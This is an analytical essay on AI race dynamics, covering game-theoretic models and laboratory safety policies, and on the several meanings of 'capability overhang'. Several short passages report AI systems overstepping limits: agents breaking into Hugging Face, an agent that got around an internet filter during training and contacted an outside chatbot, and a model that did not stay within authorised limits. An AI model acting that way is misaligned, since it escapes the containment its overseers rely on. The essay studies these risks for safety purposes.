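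| Hendrycks and colleagues: corporate race | Companies | Profit or survival | Companies rush products or automate work |
| *ARCHES*: unsafe development race | Two teams | Wealth or power | Teams have a reason to take irresponsible risks |

None of these definitions requires proof that a developer did less safety work than it would have done without a rival. This is reasonable for a list meant to warn people, but it becomes a problem when someone counts the entries as cases of harm. A reviewer should therefore note whether a developer has cut safety work or people only worry that it will.

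### Why competition need not end at the bottom

Grey and Segerie explain how racing turns into a race to the bottom. One company reduces its testing to release sooner, which improves its position relative to its competitors, so they reduce theirs to keep up. Every company ends up investing less in safety than it wanted, and their relative positions are much the same as before.

Drug companies also compete to reach the market first, but they rarely sacrifice safety to do so. A company that skimps on trials risks losing its approval and facing large lawsuits, and doctors and insurers prefer medicines with a good safety record. Grey and Segerie argue that these pressures raise the minimum safety a company can get away with. AI developers face few approval requirements and unclear liability, and their customers struggle to judge how safe a model is. The drug industry shows that intense competition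 leads to a race to the bottom only if companies also benefit from cutting safety.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

How much cutting pays depends on how many competitors there are, how much they mind losing and how far extra risk helps them win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of these three factors. It works as follows:

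1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*. Chance sets it anywhere between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI.
4. With probability *s* the AI works, and the winner gets a payoff of 1. With probability 1 − *s* there is a disaster, and every team gets 0.
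5. If a rival wins without a disaster, a team gets 1 − *e*. The number *e* stands for enmity. At 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Teams' capabilities range from 0 to μ, so a higher μ makes capability matter more relative to recklessness. A team can gain at most one point by abandoning all precautions, which rarely changes the result when μ is 10 but nearly always does when μ is 0.1.

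Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A win is worth *s* to it on average and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so winning instead of losing is worth the difference, *se*. The gain from cutting is therefore ε*se*/μ. The cost arises in the cases where the team would have won anyway, because it now wins with a more dangerous system. That cost is ε/*n*. The temptation to cut disappears when the gain and the cost are equal:

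*s* = μ/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1.

With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of *s* = 0.5, and five teams each choose 0.2. The chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Teams stop cutting safety before it reaches zero because a win is worth less when it will probably end in disaster. "The bottom" in this model is the safety level at which teams no longer benefit from further cuts, which need not be zero.

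If the two teams mind losing only half as much, so that *e* = 0.5, the formula gives *s* = 1 and the risk disappears. The same happens if enmity stays at 1 but μ doubles to 2. In both cases the teams still compete and the more capable one still wins, but neither takes any risk, so a race in this model need not become a race to the bottom.

### Why more information can raise the risk

When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take bigger risks to compensate, and safety is *s* = *c*/(*ne* − *e* + 1), again with a maximum of 1. The most capable team still wins, but it has also cut its safety in case a rival is close behind.

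If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team can overtake only by being less safe than the leader by more than Δ. If the leader is very careful, the second team can do this and still have a decent chance of avoiding disaster. The leader therefore lowers its own safety until overtaking is no longer worth the danger, which happens at *s* = Δ/*e*. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader stays ahead by choosing a safety of only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

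Putting numbers into the paper's formulas, with *e* = 1 throughout, gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest of the three information levels, but teams are sometimes safer knowing every team's capability than knowing only their own. With two teams and both *e* and μ at 0.5, the risk is about 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know every team's. Adding teams can reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. In that case,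 only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four opponents than against one.

The result gives some support to Brammer's view that publishing a technical paper can encourage racing, but for a different reason. Brammer worries that a paper shows rivals where to cut corners, while in the model information is harmful because it shows teams how close the contest is.

The numbers depend on some strong assumptions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that setting every team's payoff from a disaster to zero implies that the disaster hurts all teams equally. Each team also chooses its safety only once, and no regulator or customer punishes a bad choice. Most importantly, step 3 makes cutting safety an advantage by definition. The model can show how far a race to the bottom would go if cutting corners helps, but it provides no evidence that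 cutting corners helps real laboratories.

### Later models

Several later models change these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who follow safety procedures pay a cost and move more slowly, while those who ignore them move faster but risk a disaster that wipes out only their own gains. Such a disaster is closer to an ordinary product failure, and the risk of it gives careless developers a selfish reason to be careful. Armstrong and colleagues had in mind something more like an uncontrollable AI, which would ruin careful developers too.

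*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines whether two countries might both choose a moratorium out of self-interest. A country that pauses has a safety of 1, and one that races has a safety of 0.85. The winner of a safe contest gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, so *W* has much the same effect as enmity. Suppose *W* is 0.1 and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. If both countries pause, even one that is certain to lose gets 0.9. Racing would give it at most 0.85 on average, even if it were certain to win, so it should pause if it expects the other country to do so. If *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing and countries are again tempted to race. Much of the disagreement about whether countries are doomed to race is about how bad it would be to come second.

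In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms continuously adjust their speed, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of research on controlling AI, advances at a fixed speed *g* between those extremes. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment, and moving further above the threshold never makes this less likely.

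A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. If both firms race from the same starting point, their profits grow at α − β, compared with *g*(α − β) if both keep pace with safety, which advances at a fraction *g* of full speed. Racing adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to growth, so both firms do better by pacing together if the effective risk of disaster from racing exceeds that amount. For example, if profits would grow by 4% a year in a race and safety advances at half of full speed, racing adds two percentage points of growth, which is not worth a constant disaster risk of more than 2% a year.

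The firms may still fail to pace themselves. Fudenberg and Koh find that they race when the risk is low, and that pacing is the only equilibrium when it is high. At intermediate risk, both are possible, because each firm races if it expects the other to race and holds back if it expects the other to hold back. Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier, but it doesn't always rule out a race. In a version of the model where the danger rises in proportion to the firms' distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

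Fudenberg and Koh also differ on information, concluding that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Laboratories often have more capable models than the ones they have released. If capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a firm can break an understanding to go slowly and build a bigger lead before its rival can respond.

This is consistent with the 2013 result. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once, so they can use information only to judge how much safety they need to give up, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other and so can also use it to catch cheating. Armstrong and colleagues warn in a footnote that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs. Real laboratories release one AI model after another and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's analysis seems a better guide to whether they should disclose their internal capabilities.

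*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices and chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. This fits the version of the 2013 model in which weaker teams take greater risks, and it suggests that trailing laboratories need watching as well as the leader. The unsafe option in the experiment offered speed and a chance to catch up, so the results show how people respond to that trade-off but not how often laboratories face it.

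### What would show that competition caused a cut in safety

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits a developer's incentive to race into three parts, which are roughly wanting profits sooner (discounting), ignoring harm that falls on others (the hazard externality) and wanting to beat competitors (the contest). Only the contest depends on having a rival, so a developer might hurry even without one.

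Past industrial disasters show how hard it is to separate these motives. Hendrycks and colleagues use the Ford Pinto as an example of competition undermining safety. Under pressure from imported cars, Ford planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months, and its fuel tank could explode when another car hit it from behind. Grey and Segerie classify the same case as "indifference", because Ford discovered the problem, calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a recall, and carried on. Both descriptions could be right, since competition may explain the rushed design, but the decision not to fix the fuel tank looks more like an ordinary calculation about profit.

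The gas leak at Bhopal in 1984 is weaker evidence of racing. The company had neglected maintenance and training as the plant's profits fell. A company that is losing money may cut maintenance whether or not it is trying to beat a competitor, though people often blame the neglect at Bhopal on competitive pressure.

A convincing case against an AI developer would need evidence of four things:

- **A baseline.** The developer had carried out a safety measure before, or had firmly planned to.
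- **A real cut.** It then did less, and did not simply replace an old test with a better one.
- **A link to a rival.** Internal messages or decisions soon after a competitor's announcement would help to show this.
- **A comparison.** Similar developers under less pressure did not make the same cut at the same time.

The Uber crash is close to a complete example of race dynamics, because rivalry was partly why engineers switched off the car's emergency braking. Microsoft's launch of an AI search engine in February 2023 is a less complete example. Its chief executive announced that a race had begun, and one of its technology executives wrote in an internal email that it would be a fatal mistake to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. Within weeks, the chatbot had threatened users. These events are good evidence that Microsoft had a rival and a motive, but they do not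 show that it dropped a particular safety measure.

Statements about other people's behaviour are weaker still. *Unmitigated?* quotes an e-book by Wolters Kluwer, an information company, which warns that some vendors may be tempted to skip steps to stay competitive. This is a plausible prediction about unnamed companies, not a report that any of them has skipped steps.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

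The clearest recent evidence of race dynamics comes from AI laboratories' own rules. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that unconditional pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

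The change fits the definition of race dynamics well, because how careful Anthropic promises to be now depends partly on how far ahead of its rivals it is. The old policy also provides a baseline for judging whether safeguards were cut. But a weaker promise does not necessarily weaken safeguards in practice. To show that it did, one would need to find a model that the old policy would have stopped and the new one let through.

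OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly permits the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. The provision does not show that OpenAI has lowered its requirements, but it means that one careless release could weaken safeguards at a second company, which is how a race to the bottom starts.

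Both policies have some justification, because the world may be no safer if a careful laboratory stops and a careless one overtakes it. But every laboratory can believe that it is the careful one, and a rule that depends on being ahead gives the least protection when the race is close. In the 2013 model with public information, a narrow lead lowers the leader's level of safety.

### The pauses and calls to slow down in 2026

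Later in the year, the same two companies slowed some of their training. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

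The Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent got around an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

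These decisions are strong evidence that a laboratory can stop during a race. OpenAI delayed a flagship product without a guarantee that its competitors would wait. The decisions are weaker evidence that competition is harmless, because the pauses followed incidents or bad test results, and earlier haste could have contributed to the weak containment that allowed those incidents. The pauses were also fairly short, and OpenAI has since produced GPT-6.2 Astra. Fudenberg and Koh's model offers one explanation for why firms might both race and pause. Firms that race while the danger seems low can sensibly stop when they learn it is higher, because a disaster would end their own profits too.

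The public calls to slow down are harder to interpret. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

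The AI industry's leaders say they would like to slow down, but they may still be racing. People who felt free to slow down alone would have less need to ask everyone to do it together, so their calls fit a race in which competitors dislike where they are heading and do not trust each other to stop. Critics suspect another motive, because government intervention could protect established companies from new competitors. A better test of the companies' intentions would be whether they accept limits that put them at a disadvantage, and whether they keep to those limits when a rival gains ground.

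### When competition makes AI safer

Competition can also improve safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that competition does not always reduce safety, because incentives, liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change the outcome. It argues that an analyst has to establish the effect of competition in each setting rather than assume it.

How competition affects AI safety depends largely on who gets hurt. If customers find out that a pharmacy's chatbot gives dangerous advice, the pharmacy will lose customers to one whose chatbot does not, so competition should make both more careful about dosage. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon mostly harms people who never bought it, so its developer may lose few customers by skipping the relevant tests. Competition can therefore improve a model's accuracy while weakening its protection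 against misuse. The claim that "racing reduces safety" is too vague to check, so a reviewer should say which kind of safety is rising or falling.

Laboratories can also copy each other's precautions. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). If both companies give the evaluators real access, this will be an example of one rival strengthening its precautions to match another's. So far, like the changes to Anthropic's policy, it is evidence only of what companies promise.

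Governments can make this kind of competition more likely by setting a minimum standard, as they did for medicines. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but argues that this is difficult between states because they have no common authority. Critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. Racing can therefore reduce safety even if laboratories keep all their tests, because a government that fears falling behind may decide not to require testing.

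## Defining capability overhang

A **capability overhang** is a gap between what AI could do and what people have so far seen, built or used. Authors use the term for at least four different gaps, and the pharmacy's chatbot could have all of them:

- **Unforeseen capability.** Customers discover that the chatbot can read a doctor's handwriting from a photo, which its developer never expected.
- **Elicitation gap.** The chatbot gets many questions about drug interactions wrong until someone connects it to a medicines database. The underlying model is the same as before.
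- **Compute overhang.** The pharmacy chain already owns thousands of computers. When a developer finally writes a program that can do a pharmacist's job, the chain can run thousands of copies the same day.
- **Adoption gap.** The chatbot could check prescriptions for errors, but the staff only ask it about opening hours.

### Capabilities that developers did not foresee

IST's category covers only unforeseen capabilities. In one of Brammer's examples, from December 2022, a user got ChatGPT to imitate a virtual machine, a computer that exists only as software. The other examples are prompting techniques that improve a model's performance and failure modes that people discover long after release. Brammer adds that fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, can produce unexpected capabilities.

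Some of these examples do not fit the definition well. A failure mode is a way of going wrong rather than an ability. An ability that appears after fine-tuning may be new, in which case the original developer did not overlook it. Reviewers could make the category more consistent by limiting it to abilities the released model already has.

Measuring this gap requires knowing what the developer expected. A written forecast from before the release would help, because without one the developer could later claim to have known all along.

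In Brammer's analysis, the risk depends on the chances that an unexpected capability will appear, that it will lead to another harm such as malicious use, and that the developer will find and deal with it first. An unexpected capability is therefore a risk source. Reading handwriting is harmless in itself, but it could help someone forge a prescription. Brammer classes the risk as upstream, but users and the public would suffer most of the harm.

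IST's working group concluded that outsiders make most of the discoveries by examining or using models that have left the laboratory. This suggests letting outsiders test a model before its full release and giving them an easy way to report what they find. Wider access leads to more discoveries but also makes dangerous ones harder to contain, which is partly why Brammer's rating is highest for fully open models.

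Brammer admits that the implications of this category are "highly speculative", since nobody can evaluate an ability without knowing what it is. The category is still useful, because a developer can estimate how often surprises will occur without knowing what they will be. It can record how often its earlier models surprised it, how long each surprise took to emerge and how many were dangerous. However, surprises from weaker models may be a poor guide to stronger ones.

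### Elicitation gaps

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. An elicitation gap is the difference between how a model performs in a test and what the same model achieves with better prompts, better tools or more computation. Brammer's example of new prompting techniques also illustrates an elicitation gap, but such a gap need not surprise the developer. For example, the pharmacy's supplier may already know that a database would improve the chatbot's answers.

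*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities describes the test set-up rather than the model if it doesn't explain how the testers elicited those abilities. It cites an observation by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that models often fail a task without tools or other help and then succeed with better elicitation. It also cites METR's finding that on some tasks the elicitation method affected results much more than the model version did. A published finding that a model "cannot" do something may therefore mean only that the researchers gave it a plain prompt and no tools.

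Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analyse where such improvements come from. The authors work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that do not depend on a better base model, and they divide the current ones into three types:

- **Inference gain** comes from spending more computation while the model works on an answer. The model might reason for longer or make several attempts and combine them. With one such technique, the small model Qwen3-4B performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.
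- **Systems gain** comes from what developers build around the model, such as tools, elaborate prompts and scaffolds (software that organises the model's work into steps). Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and it became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability.
- **Asset gain** comes from something that ordinary testers do not have. A government might combine a model with classified data on pathogens or with its own list of undisclosed software flaws.

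These gains can add to one another. A hacking agent may need good tools to recognise a flaw and a lot of computation to try many ways of exploiting it.

Such gains are a problem for safety rules that depend on testing a model before release. Goemans and colleagues describe three ways these rules can become less effective. A laboratory may fail to elicit a dangerous ability, it may find the ability but be unable to control it, or the expected harm from missing an ability may rise. They call the third "overhang cost". Missing a model's ability to break into a power grid would be much worse than missing its ability to write scam messages, so the same testing error becomes more harmful as models improve.

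Building a scaffold is cheap compared with training a model, and anyone can copy a scaffold once its design is public. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Such projects put the public at risk, and the laboratory may learn of them only after it has released the model.

Goemans and colleagues recommend retesting deployed models when outsiders find better methods. They also suggest asking what an attacker could elicit with a given budget and amount of time, because a model's absolute limit is too hard to find. Forecasting could help where testing falls short. It looks most promising for inference gains, where researchers are starting to find regular relationships between computation and performance, and least promising for assets that only a government can see.

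One objection is that the base model still limits what a system can do. Big Sleep and many other impressive systems used models at or near the frontier, so controlling the model may still be the best way to control the risk. Goemans and colleagues reply that cheaper gains put dangerous abilities within reach of more people even if the best systems don't improve. This is a good answer for malicious use, where the number of capable criminals matters, but it is less convincing for loss of control, where the main worry is the most capable system. A second objection is that policies aimed at cloud providers or at companies that build on other people's models are premature. Goemans and colleagues concede that some of these policies may prove unworkable, and propose them as additions to testing the model itself.

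### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the benchmark's creators published two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the scores came from two different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it can use and remember.

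The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. Astra could carry forward notes it chose to keep, but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness preserves that reasoning between requests and uses "compaction", which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue from a summary.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows why capability overhang matters. In July, OpenAI found that the benchmark's official harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

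ARC Prize's results for Astra include the cost of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The two headline scores are each harness's best result, and they come from different effort levels. The gap is 35.9 percentage points when both harnesses run at maximum effort and 80.5 points at low effort. The better results cost less, so Astra achieved them without a larger computing budget. In Goemans and colleagues' terms, this is mainly a systems gain.

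The scores are strong evidence of an elicitation gap. Anyone who used only the Standard harness would have badly underestimated how well Astra can play these games. The same mistake could be dangerous in a safety test. If a laboratory required stronger safeguards for any model that scored at least 80% on a test of hacking skill, a gap this large could mean that the same model met the threshold with one harness and missed it with another.

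However, the scores do not show that Astra had an ability unknown to its developer. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning, uses both settings in its own products and had published the results for GPT-5.6 Sol weeks earlier, so there was no overhang by IST's definition. The scores are also little evidence of what else Astra might be able to do, because 99.9% is almost the maximum. The gap may be a different size on other tasks. Better memory helps in a long game, but it would probably make little difference to a question that Astra can answer in one reply.

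TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. For a risk assessment, however, 99.9% is the better guide, because an attacker will use the best set-up available. That set-up need not come from the model's developer. For example, Nvidia built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

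### Hardware and compute overhang

The older meaning of overhang concerns hardware rather than any existing model. In *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom imagine that computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for human-like intelligence prove very hard to find. By the time someone finds them, there could be so much cheap hardware that people could copy the new AIs until AIs outnumbered humans.

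AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses a similar definition, in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before the software does. If the software comes first, while hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a time. The World Wide Web is an example of software arriving after the hardware. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes its quick rise in popularity to the computers and modems already in many homes and offices.

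Chess provides an example with software. In 1997, IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. One analyst estimates that the modern program Stockfish could play at the same level on a desktop processor from 1994. If so, desktop computers were already powerful enough for champion-level chess before Deep Blue's victory and lacked only the software.

One way to measure this overhang is to compare the available hardware with what a single AI system needs. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 100,000 chips, and each copy of the finished model needs ten. The laboratory could then run 10,000 copies on the training chips alone. This kind of overhang can arise even if no computers were idle beforehand.

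AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines overhang as how quickly leading laboratories could improve their systems if they wanted to and governments allowed it, especially by using more computation for training. A laboratory that could soon train a model with 100 times as much computation as its largest model so far used would have an overhang of two orders of magnitude. The 2018 definition, by contrast, is mostly about running many copies of a model.

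In both cases, the worry is a sudden jump in what AI can do, which would give schools, hospitals, governments and safety researchers less time to adapt. Laboratories could keep the gap small by using new hardware as soon as it appears, or governments could slow hardware growth. The argument against pausing AI development relies on the first remedy.

### Whether a pause would create an overhang

The argument against a pause has four steps:

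1. A pause stops laboratories from training larger models, but hardware keeps getting cheaper and researchers may still find better algorithms.
2. When the pause ends, laboratories can quickly use everything that has built up in the meantime.
3. AI then improves in a jump, which gives people less time to test and adapt to it than gradual progress would.
4. The pause may therefore leave the world in more danger than if there had been no pause.

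*AI pause will likely backfire* makes a version of this argument, warning that a pause raises the chance of a "fast takeoff" in which one or a few AIs suddenly become much more capable. The essay also argues that a pause would confine safety researchers to weaker models and push development into countries with looser rules, two objections that do not depend on an overhang.

Whether a pause leads to a jump depends largely on how fast training computation grows afterwards. Suppose it normally grows fourfold each year and governments impose a two-year pause. If growth then resumes at the old rate, everything happens two years later and there is no jump. If laboratories instead return to the original trend within six months of the pause ending, they increase training computation 32-fold in those six months rather than over two and a half years.

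Even in the second case, laboratories never use more computation at any date than they would have without the pause. The world gains time before powerful systems arrive but has less time with each new generation. The extra two years are valuable if safety researchers can make real progress with today's models, but a gradual approach to more capable systems may be better if the important problems appear only in those systems.

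The gap also depends on how long the pause lasts. At the same growth rate, a two-week pause like OpenAI's in August 2026 would leave a gap of only about 5% in training computation.

Some evidence on whether catching up is likely comes from AI Impacts, which concluded that other technologies had not shown this kind of overhang. A commenter replied that most technologies are held back by research into the technology itself, while AI may be held back by computing power, which will get cheaper with or without a pause. This is a reasonable doubt about the comparison, but it doesn't provide an example of an overhang.

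*Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* rejects the idea that constant development would keep progress gradual. An AI that needed much of the world's computing power might discover better algorithms and chip designs, which would soon make it possible to run thousands of faster AIs. There is plenty of room for such efficiency gains, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person uses about as much energy as a large light bulb. The article adds that encountering stronger AIs sooner does not help anyone learn how to make them care about what their designers want.

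These replies work well against the claim that laboratories should race ahead, but less well against the claim that a pause has downsides, because a jump after a pause could also take AI past such a threshold. The article also accuses Sam Altman of inconsistency because he used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly and then set out to build far more hardware. This is a reason to doubt his commitment to the argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

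People also use "overhang risk" to support claims of different strength. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes the claim that a pause would do more harm than good from the claim that it would help less than people expect. The two-year example supports the second, weaker claim if laboratories catch up. To support the stronger claim, a critic of pausing would also have to show that the jump does more damage than the extra time prevents.

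It is also unclear how much of an overhang exists today. In *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant argued that any hardware overhang had probably been used up already and could only happen once. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* argues that a shortage of computing power has replaced the surplus. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* responds to a critic of pauses who lists a "minimal compute overhang" among the reasons AI development is going well. The critic fears that development after a pause would happen in worse conditions, and the response objects that this treats a pause as a random draw from a fixed set of possible futures.

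If computing power is scarce now, most of the overhang would have to build up during a pause. This could happen if training stopped for a long time while chip factories kept expanding. A pause that also limited the supply of chips would leave less hardware available when it ended, but would be harder to enforce.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers when a pause would most benefit people already alive. In many versions of his model, the best strategy is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Researchers could then study the system that worries them rather than a weaker substitute. But during such a pause, the finished system and the computers to run it would both be ready, a situation close to the hardware overhang he and Muehlhauser described in 2014. A laboratory that broke an agreement to pause could deploy many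 copies at once. The paper acknowledges that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

### OpenAI's adoption gap

In January 2026, OpenAI gave the term an economic meaning. Its *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the capability overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), which OpenAI published days later, compares what AI tools can do with how typical users use them. Use and value can differ, since a person may use AI a great deal and gain little from it.

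The report estimates the gap by counting reasoning tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates while working towards an answer. OpenAI calls this measure "thinking capabilities". To compare people with similar access, it looked at subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month. The main findings are:

- A power user, at the 95th percentile, uses seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and almost three times as many per message.
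- The average OpenAI employee uses 15 times as many as the typical Plus user, and more than five times as many per message.
- Across more than 70 countries, users in the leading countries use three times as many per person as users in the lagging ones.
- Some paying users of ChatGPT Enterprise have never tried its more advanced tools, even though they are active each month. The share is 12% for search, 14% for reasoning and 19% for data analysis.

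These figures are good evidence that people use ChatGPT very differently, but weak evidence of how much value they are missing. Reasoning tokens measure how much reasoning the model does, so someone who asks a clear question and gets a quick answer looks like a less advanced user than someone who gives the model a long, pointless task. The report also compares users with one another rather than with the most that AI could do for them, and OpenAI acknowledges that this is an imperfect proxy. The report cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. This correlation is based on workers' own estimates, and people whose work suits those features may have more reason to use them.

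The country ranking may also reflect who pays for ChatGPT in each country more than how well the country uses AI. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam have the highest average use of reasoning, ahead of many richer countries. OpenAI notes that a $20 subscription takes a larger share of income in poorer countries, so subscribers there may be unusually intensive users. OpenAI thinks its figures understate the overall gap because they leave out most use by its most advanced customers.

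This gap harms people who miss out on the benefits of AI. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) warns that some countries could fall behind in ways that are hard to reverse. He leads OpenAI for Countries, which offers governments help with education, training, health and other uses of AI. Better training could help people benefit from AI, but OpenAI also sells the product it wants countries to use more. To know whether greater use was helping, a government would need evidence of better health care or higher productivity, not just a rise in token use.

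Mollick (2026) describes the same gap in *The Overhang* without relying on OpenAI's measure. He argues that current models could already transform large parts of the economy and do weeks of human work with proper guidance, but that human institutions are too slow to keep up.

That observation can also support slower development. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that people could keep finding new uses for existing models even if laboratories stopped building more powerful ones. On this view, a pause would sacrifice fewer benefits than it first appears to. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) notes that leading laboratories also have a commercial motive to slow down, because it would give them time to reduce the overhangs their own progress has caused.

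### Separate names for separate gaps

The same policy can narrow one gap and widen another. During a pause on training, the adoption and elicitation gaps might shrink as businesses found more uses for existing models and testers studied them more thoroughly, while the compute overhang could grow. Faster adoption would create value, but it would also give more people a reason to build scaffolds, some of which might bring out dangerous abilities that the original tests missed.

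| Gap | What to measure | Who bears the risk | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen capability (Brammer) | The developer's forecast against what people discover | Users and the public | Outside testing and reporting |
| Elicitation gap (Goemans and colleagues) | The same model with different tools, prompts and computation | People harmed by abilities that tests missed | Repeated testing after release |
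| Compute overhang (AI Impacts) | Available hardware against what AI systems need or now use | Society as a whole | Gradual development or limits on hardware |
| Adoption gap (OpenAI) | Possible benefits against actual benefits | People and countries that miss out | Training and wider adoption |

Even the term "compute overhang" is ambiguous. One participant in a forum discussion asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant and received several answers, most commonly that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The participant thought this definition was useless because good enough algorithms would need very little hardware. Others replied that it is still worth asking whether AI is only one or two easy discoveries away from such algorithms. The participant suggested a standard definition based on how quickly laboratories could scale up their largest training runs, but thought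 people would do better to avoid the term or define it every time.

"Unforeseen capability" would be a clearer heading for IST's category than "capability overhang". Elicitation gaps deserve their own entry because testers can look for them even when nothing has surprised the developer. Compute overhang belongs with risk sources such as racing, since it can make a sudden jump in capability more likely but does not itself harm anyone. An adoption gap is mostly a missed benefit, so it belongs in a risk taxonomy only if the taxonomy also covers harms such as growing inequality between countries.

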